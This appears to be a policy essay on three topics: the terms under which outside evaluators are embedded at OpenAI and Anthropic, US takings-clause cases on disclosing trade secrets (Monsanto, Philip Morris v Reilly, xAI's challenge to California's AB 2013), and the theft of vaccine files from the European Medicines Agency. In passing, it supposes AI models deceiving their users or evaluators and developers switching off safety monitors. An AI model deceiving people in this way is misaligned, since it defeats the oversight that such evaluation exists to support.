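In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment to give them access similar to employees'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

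On September 18, a group of evaluators and academics set out what they thought this would require in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and more than 200 had by mid-October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks developers to narrow their NDAs and to let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Developers could still make time-limited redactions, but only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

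The time limit would be a change, because a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in 18 months, and most of the earlier agreements don't require anyone to restore the missing passage. The letter does not specify who would decide whether an interest is critical. Some of the signatories work for organisations that would get the access, although they signed in a personal capacity. This does not make their conditions wrong, but a developer could fairly ask for equally firm rules on how evaluators protect its secrets.

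Negotiations were difficult despite the pledges. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish and still wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

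Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

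A developer with a right of approval over an evaluator's report can block it, or delay it until the evaluator rewrites the conclusion. A developer that can only redact has to let the conclusion stand, but it may be able to remove the evidence. For example, if an evaluator finds 40 serious rule violations in 1,000 internal runs and the developer redacts both numbers, the public will read that violations occurred in "some runs", which could mean one or 900. The reader's main protection is then the evaluator's right to say that the redaction was important.

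Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is a sensible way to limit leaks, since a company has no record of how a new partner handles secrets. It is harder to defend as a way to manage what evaluators conclude, because an evaluator on probation has the most reason to please the company and would publish its first reports under the tightest control. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still deciding what Faculty could see and how it would report.

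Both companies were also concerned that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A large consultancy could manage the staffing restriction, but an evaluation organisation with a few dozen staff would need a separate team for each company, which would make an exercise like METR's four-company pilot more expensive. Having employees observe could also make the evaluators' work harder, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision in front of a colleague.

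American federal policy does not settle these questions. In late September, President Trump and AI executives signed a one-page White House accord that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how evaluators should do the work.

### OpenAI's November pilots

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can access unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assignment.

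Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's chief executive had signed the September letter, and the pilot meets some of the letter's conditions better than others.

| Condition in the September letter | Terms of the pilots |
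|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, with two restrictions on content. OpenAI approves the staff it sends |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations, each with its own assignment |
| Narrow, time-limited redactions | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
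| Direct contact with the company's board | Transluce can raise disputes with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings |
| Protection from retaliation | Transluce's announcement lists none |
| Access like that of senior staff who do similar work | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

Besides the redactions, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one. This restriction is serious because an internal model was among those involved in the Hugging Face attack, and a similar rule would have kept part of METR's report from the public. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep an unreleased product secret from competitors, but the ban covers safety findings as well as hints about the next launch. A narrower rule could let Transluce publish safety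 findings without identifying the model.

The board committee partly makes up for this. Its members will read the complete findings, and they are better placed than the public to make OpenAI act on them. But they belong to the organisation under review, so outsiders will have to trust them to press the company when a problem is expensive to fix.

Apollo Research has a longer assignment, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. This is clear progress, because a contract excerpt OpenAI had published a year earlier made such terms confidential. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes a further term that lets OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

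Conversations with employees are more restricted. OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to inform OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

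Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it found. If the logs were outside its agreed access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule is useful because an engineer can be mistaken. But the request could also reveal who had talked, especially if only a few approved employees knew about the monitor. METR had more freedom at Anthropic in 2025, when it could contact employees privately.

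Employees' fear of speaking to outside evaluators may matter as much as the formal rules. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but employees who have heard both may decide it is safer to say nothing to evaluators.

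Critics compared the pilots with Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might learn what employees worry about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

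The assignments are also narrow. METR had proposed a broader survey, but it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training, which thezvi compares to contract work. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its published safety commitments, which an Illinois auditor will have to do.

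Transluce was due to start the pilot in early December 2026 and hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment. During the pilot, it can ask for more access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Other developers and evaluators could use this information when negotiating their own agreements.

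## Pesticides, cigarettes and training data: when courts treat disclosure as a taking of property

The evaluators working at OpenAI can publish only what their agreements with the company allow. A legislature could instead order developers to publish information, or let a regulator release files it received in confidence. In the United States, a developer might argue that either step takes its property. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and courts have applied it to trade secrets. The main precedents concern pesticides and cigarettes. xAI is now relying on the clause to challenge a California law on training data.

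### Monsanto's pesticide studies

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit studies of its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the EPA disclose most safety data to the public and, eventually, rely on one company's studies when assessing a competitor's product. Monsanto sued, and a district court barred the agency from applying these provisions.

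In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that order but accepted part of Monsanto's argument. It held that the Takings Clause protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. Disclosure can destroy that property even if the owner keeps using the data.

To decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking, courts usually consider its economic impact, the character of the government's action, and whether the regulation interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". An expectation is reasonable if the owner had good grounds for it, such as a promise in a statute, and not just a hope that officials would be discreet. The justices found the third factor decisive in Monsanto's case, and whether the company had a reasonable expectation depended on when it had filed each study.

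| Date of filing | What the pesticide law provided | Effect of later use or disclosure by the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about the secrecy of safety data | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data that the company marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed | Possible taking |
| From October 1, 1978 | Exclusive use for ten years for new ingredients, but public access to most safety data | No taking |

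For the earliest studies, Monsanto could cite only the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that also covers federal employees who review AI models today. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act punishes unauthorised disclosure but does not guarantee secrecy to companies that submit data. The Court reasoned that Monsanto, in an industry under so much public scrutiny, should have foreseen that Congress might authorise disclosure.

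Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law promised secrecy, and Monsanto submitted its studies relying on that promise. After 1978, the company knew that the EPA might disclose what it filed, but it filed anyway because it wanted to sell its products. The government may require companies to accept possible disclosure as a condition of registration if the condition is "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest". A company that didn't want to accept this condition could choose to sell its pesticide only outside the United States.

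Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with the majority about public disclosure of the pre-1972 studies. The Trade Secrets Act already banned it and carried criminal penalties for officials, while the 1972 promise penalized officials only if they meant to defraud. She saw no reason why a company with good lawyers could rely on a promise only if it appeared in the pesticide law. Her objection is persuasive, but the majority's rule makes it easier for legislators to tell which words will bind them. An AI developer is therefore safer getting an express promise before it files.

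### Compensation and what it covers

The justices did not forbid the EPA to use or disclose any of the studies, even those from the middle period. When the government lawfully takes property for a public purpose, the owner generally can't stop it but can sue for compensation afterwards. A federal law called the Tucker Act allows such claims against the United States. The court found no constitutional fault in the pesticide law provisions at issue and left them all in force, contrary to Hattingh's statement that it struck down part of the law. A promise of confidentiality therefore doesn't prevent later disclosure, but it lets the owner seek compensation for it.

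Competitors might pay part of the compensation. Under the 1978 law, a company that relied on another's studies within 15 years of their submission had to offer payment, and an arbitrator set the amount if the two could not agree. If that payment covered the loss, the government would owe nothing. The law did not require competitors to pay for public disclosure.

The justices also limited which losses the government must compensate. If published studies show that a pesticide has harmful side effects and farmers stop buying it, the government owes the manufacturer nothing, because the sales were lost when the product became worth less to farmers, not when competitors caught up. Suppose a regulator publishes a developer's file, and the developer loses $20 million because rivals copy its method for filtering data and $30 million because customers learn that its model often deceives its users.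 Only the $20 million could form part of a takings claim.

### Massachusetts and the cigarette recipes

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give its health department a list of the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The department would publish information from the lists if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so "could reduce risks to public health", and if the state attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

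The companies had spent millions of dollars on their recipes. They had tried and failed to work out each other's recipes through chemical analysis, but said that an ordered list of ingredients would make this much easier. They already complied with disclosure laws in Texas and Minnesota and had never challenged either. Texas received similar lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential, and Minnesota published only whether a product contained certain substances, such as arsenic or formaldehyde. The companies objected in Massachusetts because the state might publish the recipes it received.

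In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the tobacco companies, but each judge gave a different analysis.

Judge Juan Torruella weighed all three factors. The companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and no other American government published full recipes. The economic harm could be enormous, since a brand like Marlboro was worth billions. The decisive factor for him was that the state could destroy a secret entirely because publication "could" help. He doubted that it would help much, since a dangerous additive might go unnoticed in a long list.

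Judge Bruce Selya thought the analysis should have stopped at the first step. He read *Monsanto* to mean that once a company reasonably expects secrecy, disclosure is a taking and the state has to pay, however good its reasons. Torruella replied that this reading would threaten many existing laws, including one that requires the EPA to disclose trade secrets about chemicals when health or the environment requires it.

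Judge Kermit Lipez agreed that publishing a whole recipe would almost certainly be a taking. But the state might publish only the harmful ingredients, and he thought that would be constitutional. The state also had to give 60 days' notice, and a company could block publication by suing within that time. Lipez would have left the law in place and let the companies challenge particular disclosures.

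None of the three objected to the state reading the lists in confidence. They disagreed about how much it had to limit publication in advance. Massachusetts might have won if its law had named the substances it wanted to publish.

The state also argued that the companies had a choice, since they could stop selling in Massachusetts. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received valuable benefits in exchange for its data, a registration and a period of exclusive use, whereas Massachusetts offered only permission to sell a legal product. That distinction seems weak, because a pesticide company wants a registration mainly to sell a legal product. But it matters for AI, since American developers generally don't need a licence to release a model.

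The court also left in place an order stopping the state from enforcing the law, a remedy Monsanto did not get. Under *Monsanto*, the companies could normally have sought only compensation, but Massachusetts had not raised that point on appeal.

### An AI disclosure law in two versions

We can apply the same test to a hypothetical state law that requires each large developer, from 2027, to file a full account of how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. In 2030, after a serious accident, the state wants to publish the accounts it holds.

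In the first version of the law, the state promises to keep secret whatever a developer marks as a trade secret. A developer that filed a new testing method in 2028 relied on that promise, as Monsanto did in the 1970s. If the method is still secret and competitors could profit from it, publishing it would probably be a taking, and the state would have to pay the developer for the lost advantage. The legislature could remove the promise for filings made from 2030, but publishing the older files would still be expensive.

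In the second version, the state reserves the right to publish, after 60 days' notice, anything the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. A developer that files under this version knows the terms, so it would have little ground to complain if the state followed them in 2030.

The developer could, however, refuse to file in 2027 and go to court first, as the tobacco companies did. A judge who shared Selya's view would probably rule for the developer. One who shared Torruella's would ask how much publication would help the public, and "needs" is a stricter standard than "could". The state could strengthen its position by offering something in return. Hattingh suggests a registration or a safe harbour, which would protect developers that meet certain conditions from some legal claims.

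### xAI's suit against California

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, differs from both versions because developers publish the information themselves and file nothing with the state. Developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California have to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from CAIDP, a non-profit that supports the law, the summary includes who supplied or owns the datasets, how large they are, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data.

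xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and asked in January for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. The company made three constitutional claims. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its description of AB 2013 as a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. In its motion, xAI stressed how much time and money developers spend finding good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

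Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction in early March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he let xAI bring the case because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company. But to win on the Takings Clause, xAI had to show that AB 2013 would make it disclose actual trade secrets, and he found its argument too abstract. He also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed on its other two claims.

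This was difficult for xAI to prove. A particular dataset that no competitor knows about may well be a trade secret, but the fact that a model learned partly from public web pages is not. CAIDP notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures under the law, which suggests that a developer can write a summary without revealing its most valuable data. xAI's claim that the law is vague doesn't help either, since a company that can't tell what it has to disclose will struggle to show that it has to disclose a secret. xAI could reply that an unclear law leaves it exposed to the broadest interpretation, and it could still give the court details of specific datasets under seal.

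The judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for an emergency order, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. Some accounts overstate the ruling, including AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, which calls it the first federal decision to uphold a state AI transparency law.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California answered in July that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in support of the state, which argues that such laws let people make informed decisions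 as consumers and citizens.

The three judges appeared sceptical of xAI at the hearing on November 18, 2026. They cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions do not always predict their votes, and the court had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so even if California wins, xAI could still return to the district court with better evidence.

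Both California and xAI can draw on the older cases. California can argue that a high-level summary is closer to Minnesota's notice about arsenic than to a complete cigarette recipe. It can also argue that any developer that has bought data since the state enacted AB 2013 in September 2024 knew it would have to describe that data. xAI can answer that it launched in 2023 and may have chosen some of its data before AB 2013 became law. In *Reilly*, Torruella also denied that a state can defeat a reasonable expectation merely by passing a law against it, but his opinion doesn't bind the Ninth Circuit, and no other judge joined his reasoning.

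### What a published summary can do

If California wins, the public will keep the summaries, but they may be of limited use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws of this kind. The required disclosures may not serve the law's stated goals, the authorities may be unable to enforce the requirements, and the disclosures may not change how developers or the public behave.

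To examine the first gap, Shen and colleagues matched each goal with the least disclosure that would achieve it.

| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Would a high-level summary be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the training data contains personal information | A description of the data | Yes, if accurate |
| Learn whether the developer licensed its data | A description of its sources and licences | Yes, if accurate |
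| Find out whether the developer used a particular book or drawing | A yes-or-no answer about that work | No |
| Check whether the data represents the population fairly | A large random sample, or all the data | No |

An illustrator who suspects that xAI's Grok learned from her drawings might find a dataset and a collection period worth investigating, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). But AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Testing Grok wouldn't settle whether it learned from her drawings either, because a model can learn from a drawing without reproducing it. Even full access to the data wouldn't reliably show whether a model is biased. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, and that a model trained on representative data can still be unfair.

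California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's general law against unfair competition. Penalties under that law are at most $2,500 per violation, far below the maximum fines under the EU's AI Act. If a court counted each missing summary as one violation, a developer with ten systems without summaries would owe at most $25,000. An artist who sued under the same law would have to show a financial loss from the missing disclosure itself, which is harder than showing a loss from the copying.

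An honest summary could cost the developer much more if it helps authors sue over copyright. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, show that companies can also comply badly. In a 1994 US Food and Drug Administration sample, 48% of products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

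The third gap is that even accurate summaries may give developers little reason to change how they collect data, because people may not read the summaries or may have no alternative product to choose.

A summary that identifies the datasets more precisely would help the illustrator more, but xAI could also more easily show that it contains a trade secret. A yes-or-no search might ease this problem by answering her question without listing everything else. A competitor could still reconstruct much of the list by submitting millions of queries, so the operator would have to limit them. Someone would also need access to the real dataset to check that the answers were true, and a regulator or auditor could do that in confidence.

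### Confidential filing and later publication

Developers can use the Texas law to argue that confidential filing avoids the constitutional problem. Texas got the same kind of recipe that Massachusetts wanted, and the companies never sued over the Texas law. A regulator that reads a secret without publishing it does not destroy the secret's competitive value. The regulator can still act on what it learns, for example by ordering another test, if the law allows it.

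However, a promise of secrecy limits how an agency uses information as well as whether it publishes it. The EPA could owe compensation just for using the 1970s studies to assess a competitor's pesticide. An AI regulator bound by a similarly broad promise might have to pay if it used one developer's secret test results to approve another's model.

Hattingh warns that an unqualified right to secrecy also creates an expectation that companies can later use against a disclosure law. The redaction rules in California, New York and Illinois carry that risk. If a state tightens its rules after developers have relied on them for ten years, the developers can argue that they invested in their methods expecting those methods to stay secret.

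Under *Monsanto*, this danger seems manageable. The 1972 promise protected only what companies filed while it was in force, and Congress ended it for new filings in 1978. Old filings about AI models should also lose their value much faster than pesticide data. A pesticide could take 14 to 22 years to develop, whereas AI developers now replace their models within months. A secret filed in 2027 may be worth little by 2031, and the state would then owe little compensation for publishing it. But the public will usually need the information while the model is in use, when compensation would be highest.

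*Reilly* makes the warning more serious, because Torruella and Selya found that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy even though they had been promised nothing about the lists. Torruella looked at how American law had generally treated such secrets, so a public-interest exception passed today could influence how a later court sees AI. The exception would help less with a judge like Selya, who thought a company could reasonably expect to keep any secret it had not yet handed over.

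Legislators can make some information public and keep the rest confidential. The 1978 pesticide law made safety results public but protected manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. Hattingh notes that California already excludes some health and safety data from trade-secret protection in other industries. An AI law could similarly make certain test results public, such as how often a model deceived its evaluators, while keeping the training method confidential.

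Developers would probably be somewhat less candid. A developer that knows the state may publish its filing has a reason to write less, especially if the law does not specify the contents. The legislature could reduce that problem by listing the questions each filing has to answer and marking in advance which answers the state may publish. A developer would then know before filing which parts it could reasonably expect to stay secret.

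## The European Medicines Agency: confidential files stolen from a regulator

After *Monsanto*, an American company can seek compensation if a regulator publishes secrets it had promised to keep. Someone can also steal a company's secrets from the regulator, as happened in 2020 at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator in Amsterdam, while it was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines.

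### What the companies had filed

EMA let companies file data in stages to save time during the pandemic. BioNTech, the German company that developed a vaccine with Pfizer, sent laboratory and animal test results on October 5, 2020, data on manufacturing quality on November 6, and its formal application on November 30, according to EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021), which uses the vaccine's brand name. The manufacturing data covered each production step, the permitted ranges for important settings, and the suppliers of two new fats that enclose the vaccine's RNA. A competitor working on a similar vaccine could have saved a lot of time with such a file.

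The intruders also got access to documents that Moderna had exchanged with EMA in talks before its own application, according to NetSec.news' *Hackers Behind European Medicines Agency Cyberattack Publish Stolen COVID-19 Vaccine Data*.

### The discovery

EMA found the intrusion on December 1, after someone noticed a suspicious login. It began its formal review of BioNTech's application the same day. NL Times' *Russian spies had access to EMA systems for four months*, which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, reports that Russian attackers could read EMA's information for at least four months. If those months ended with the discovery, the attackers were inside before BioNTech had filed anything. According to Reuters (2021), sources in an earlier De Volkskrant article blamed both a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies. EMA's public statements do not name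 an attacker.

The agency announced the attack on December 9 in a notice of a few sentences. That day, eight days after EMA discovered the problem, BioNTech learned that intruders had opened some of its documents. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) stressed that nobody had broken into the company's systems or Pfizer's. Hyppönen (2020), in *Mikko Hyppönen comment*, pointed out that BioNTech had defended its research on its own computers but could not protect it once the regulator had it.

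EMA later reported that the breach had reached only one IT application and that the intruders had mainly looked for Covid-19 data. The review of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine stayed on schedule. EMA had promised a decision by December 29, according to AFP's *Cyberattack 'won't affect vaccine delivery timeline'* (2020), and recommended approval on December 21.

### Genuine emails, misleading selection

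Stolen documents were on hacking forums by December 31, according to NetSec.news. On January 11, 2021, the Italian security company Yarix said it had found 50 files about the vaccine's authorisation (FDAnews, *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*). EMA confirmed the leak the next day. Anonymous senders also emailed copies to journalists and academics around the world. The medical journal BMJ received some and described them in *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021). The article reports that more than 40 megabytes of material was published online.

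On January 15, EMA added that the leak included confidential staff emails from November, and that the thieves had manipulated some of them in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed* noted that EMA did not explain what they had changed. EMA said in a later statement that the individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had selected and combined material from different people's mailboxes and added their own titles.

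The later statement makes the leaked figures much more credible, because a misleading title doesn't change a number inside a genuine email. Readers in mid-January could not have known this. EMA could have shown them the originals, but those contained information it was supposed to protect, and the police were still investigating. A regulator that has promised confidentiality may therefore find it hard to correct a distorted leak. The damage to public confidence seems to have been small, at least in the Netherlands. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analysis by the Dutch government's Ministerie van VWS, concluded that the leak was not, so far, undermining Dutch trust in vaccines.

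### The fall in RNA integrity

The vaccine contains RNA that the body's cells use to make a coronavirus protein. Broken RNA generally doesn't work, so manufacturers measure RNA integrity, the percentage of the RNA that is intact. On November 23, a senior EMA official wrote in an email that integrity had fallen from about 78% in the clinical trial batches to 55% in the proposed commercial batches. Nobody yet knew why, or how much it mattered. Two days later, another email relayed news from the United States that the latest batches were back to around 70–75%.

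L'Indipendente (2021) reports that the French newspaper Le Monde found similar figures in the files. Each dose contains 30 micrograms of RNA, so the percentages roughly indicate how much usable RNA a patient would have received.

| Batches | RNA integrity | Intact RNA per dose, in micrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials, email of November 23 | about 78% | 23.4 |
| Proposed commercial batches, same email | 55% | 16.5 |
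| Latest batches, email of November 25 | 70–75% | 21.0–22.5 |
| Clinical trials, Le Monde | 69–81% | 20.7–24.3 |
| Commercial batches, Le Monde | 59% on average | 17.7 |

Based on the figures in the first email, a commercial dose would have contained about 30% less intact RNA than the trial doses. The EMA raised a major objection, which a company normally has to resolve before approval.

The BMJ considered it unclear how the EMA's concerns had been resolved, but the agency's assessment report partly explains this. For commercial production, the companies had increased the scale and changed the DNA template from which they copied the RNA. Further tests showed that two of RNA's building blocks could run short, though the companies had believed they were supplying more than enough. When they added more, RNA integrity rose closer to the levels in the trial batches.

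EMA then accepted the vaccine on the condition that the companies study the RNA fragments further, review their quality limits as more data came in, and supply more evidence that commercial production was consistent. The agency acknowledged that the data did not fully settle whether fragments might produce unintended proteins. A later review, *mRNA vaccines*, cites research by Pfizer showing that fragments without the tail found at the end of a complete RNA molecule produce no protein. This finding is reassuring about safety, but it also confirms that a batch with more of these fragments delivers less working vaccine.

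### What EMA published and what it kept confidential

When EMA recommended the vaccine, it promised to publish its assessment report within days. The published report describes the fall in integrity, the objection and the remedy, but EMA first removed commercially confidential information, including the percentages and the minimum integrity it would accept. EMA therefore exaggerated when it said on January 15 that "full details" of its assessments were public.

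In the report, EMA describes the commercial batches as containing damaged RNA "at somewhat higher levels" than the trial batches. If 78% of the RNA in the trial batches was intact, about 22% was damaged. The damaged share would have been 45% in the first commercial batches and 25–30% in the later ones. "Somewhat higher" is a fair description of the later batches but not of the first, where the share had roughly doubled. Without the figures, a doctor reading the report could not tell whether EMA meant a small increase or a doubling.

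The BMJ asked regulators and manufacturers what level of integrity they considered acceptable, and none gave a figure. Britain's medicines regulator replied that the limit was commercially confidential. The US Food and Drug Administration referred the journal to Pfizer, which declined to answer. Moderna also declined, and CureVac, a third manufacturer, said it was too early to give details.

They were more willing to discuss the outcome. EMA told the journal that the amount of damaged RNA was too low to pose a safety risk, but did not comment on whether it affected the vaccine's effectiveness. Health Canada said Pfizer had investigated the cause and brought RNA integrity back in line with the trial batches. Pfizer said that a German public laboratory tests every batch before release in Europe. This is a safeguard, but outsiders cannot see the limits the laboratory tests against. Pfizer also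 described such exchanges with regulators as a normal part of a review, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine faced EMA manufacturing concerns ahead of emergency nod*. That is reasonable, since raising objections is part of a regulator's job.

The case for keeping the minimum integrity limit secret looks weak. A competitor would learn what regulators accept, which might save it some negotiation, but not how to reach that level. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EMA may withhold a company's documents for commercial reasons only if the company proves a risk of concrete harm, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2020* (2021). The ruling concerned clinical and toxicology reports. If a court applied the same test to the integrity limit, Pfizer would have to show how publishing a single percentage would hurt it. Pfizer could much more easily justify keeping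 the production settings secret.

EMA's staff could raise the objection because they had detailed results from individual batches. In a short summary, the companies might have reported only that the commercial vaccine was comparable to the trial vaccine. The theft gives companies a reason to share less with regulators, but the objection shows that detailed data can help regulators find problems.

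### The American chemical security files

In January 2024 an intruder got into a system at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later helped design the federal framework for AI models. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT)* describes the system as an online portal for the surveys and security plans that chemical facilities had to submit.

The files would have been useful to a terrorist because they included the quantities of dangerous chemicals at each site, how the site stored them, assessments of its weak points, and the types of fences, locks and alarms it used. The portal also held names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers of people CISA had checked for links to terrorism.

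CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data or moved beyond the first device, according to its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The files were encrypted, and the intruder could not access the keys. Still, CISA could not rule out that someone had read the files, and it treated the intrusion as a major incident because of the number of people and companies potentially affected. CISA (2024) sent its letters to facilities on June 20, almost five months after the intrusion. The companies whose documents were stolen from EMA knew that criminals had them because the documents appeared online, but chemical plants had to decide whether to change their locks and alarms without knowing whether anyone had seen their security plans.

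CISA also kept some of this information after it lost the power to collect it. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Site Security Plan (SSP) Revisions* explains that the programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023, so the agency could no longer require companies to file anything. The old files were still in the portal six months later. CISA had a reason to keep them, since Congress might have revived the programme, but in the meantime they did little for chemical security and could be stolen.

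### Protecting the files, and the costs

The AI Act requires authorities to have adequate cybersecurity, but in 2022 the European Court of Auditors' *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* concluded that EU institutions' preparedness did not match the threats they faced. According to SecurityWeek, the auditors cited the attack on EMA and warned that a weakness in one body could expose others. Dutch police had warned in 2021 that EMA's attackers might have access to other European institutions, but NL Times reports that nobody acted on the warning.

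A regulator's simplest protection against theft is to collect less information. The AI Act's documentation form, for example, gives national authorities ranges instead of exact values, though this makes a developer's figures harder to check. Collecting less can also make a breach harder to deal with. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so after its breach it had to ask their employers to warn them.

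Officials could also read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as Illinois auditors may have to do. The regulator then has no copy to lose, but it has to pay for travel and can't easily return to a document when it has a new question. The company may be able to see which pages interest the officials. EMA could hardly have worked this way in 2020. It circulated its assessments to committee members from across the EU, and inspectors had to examine two American plants remotely because of the pandemic.

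Reading the files on site would not have kept the integrity figures secret either, because they leaked from an official's email. The regulator would also have to control what its staff write down afterwards. It could, for instance, keep all discussion of a file inside one secure system, but this would slow down consultation with colleagues and foreign regulators. In November 2020, EMA was discussing the integrity problem with its American and Canadian counterparts, which probably helped to resolve it.

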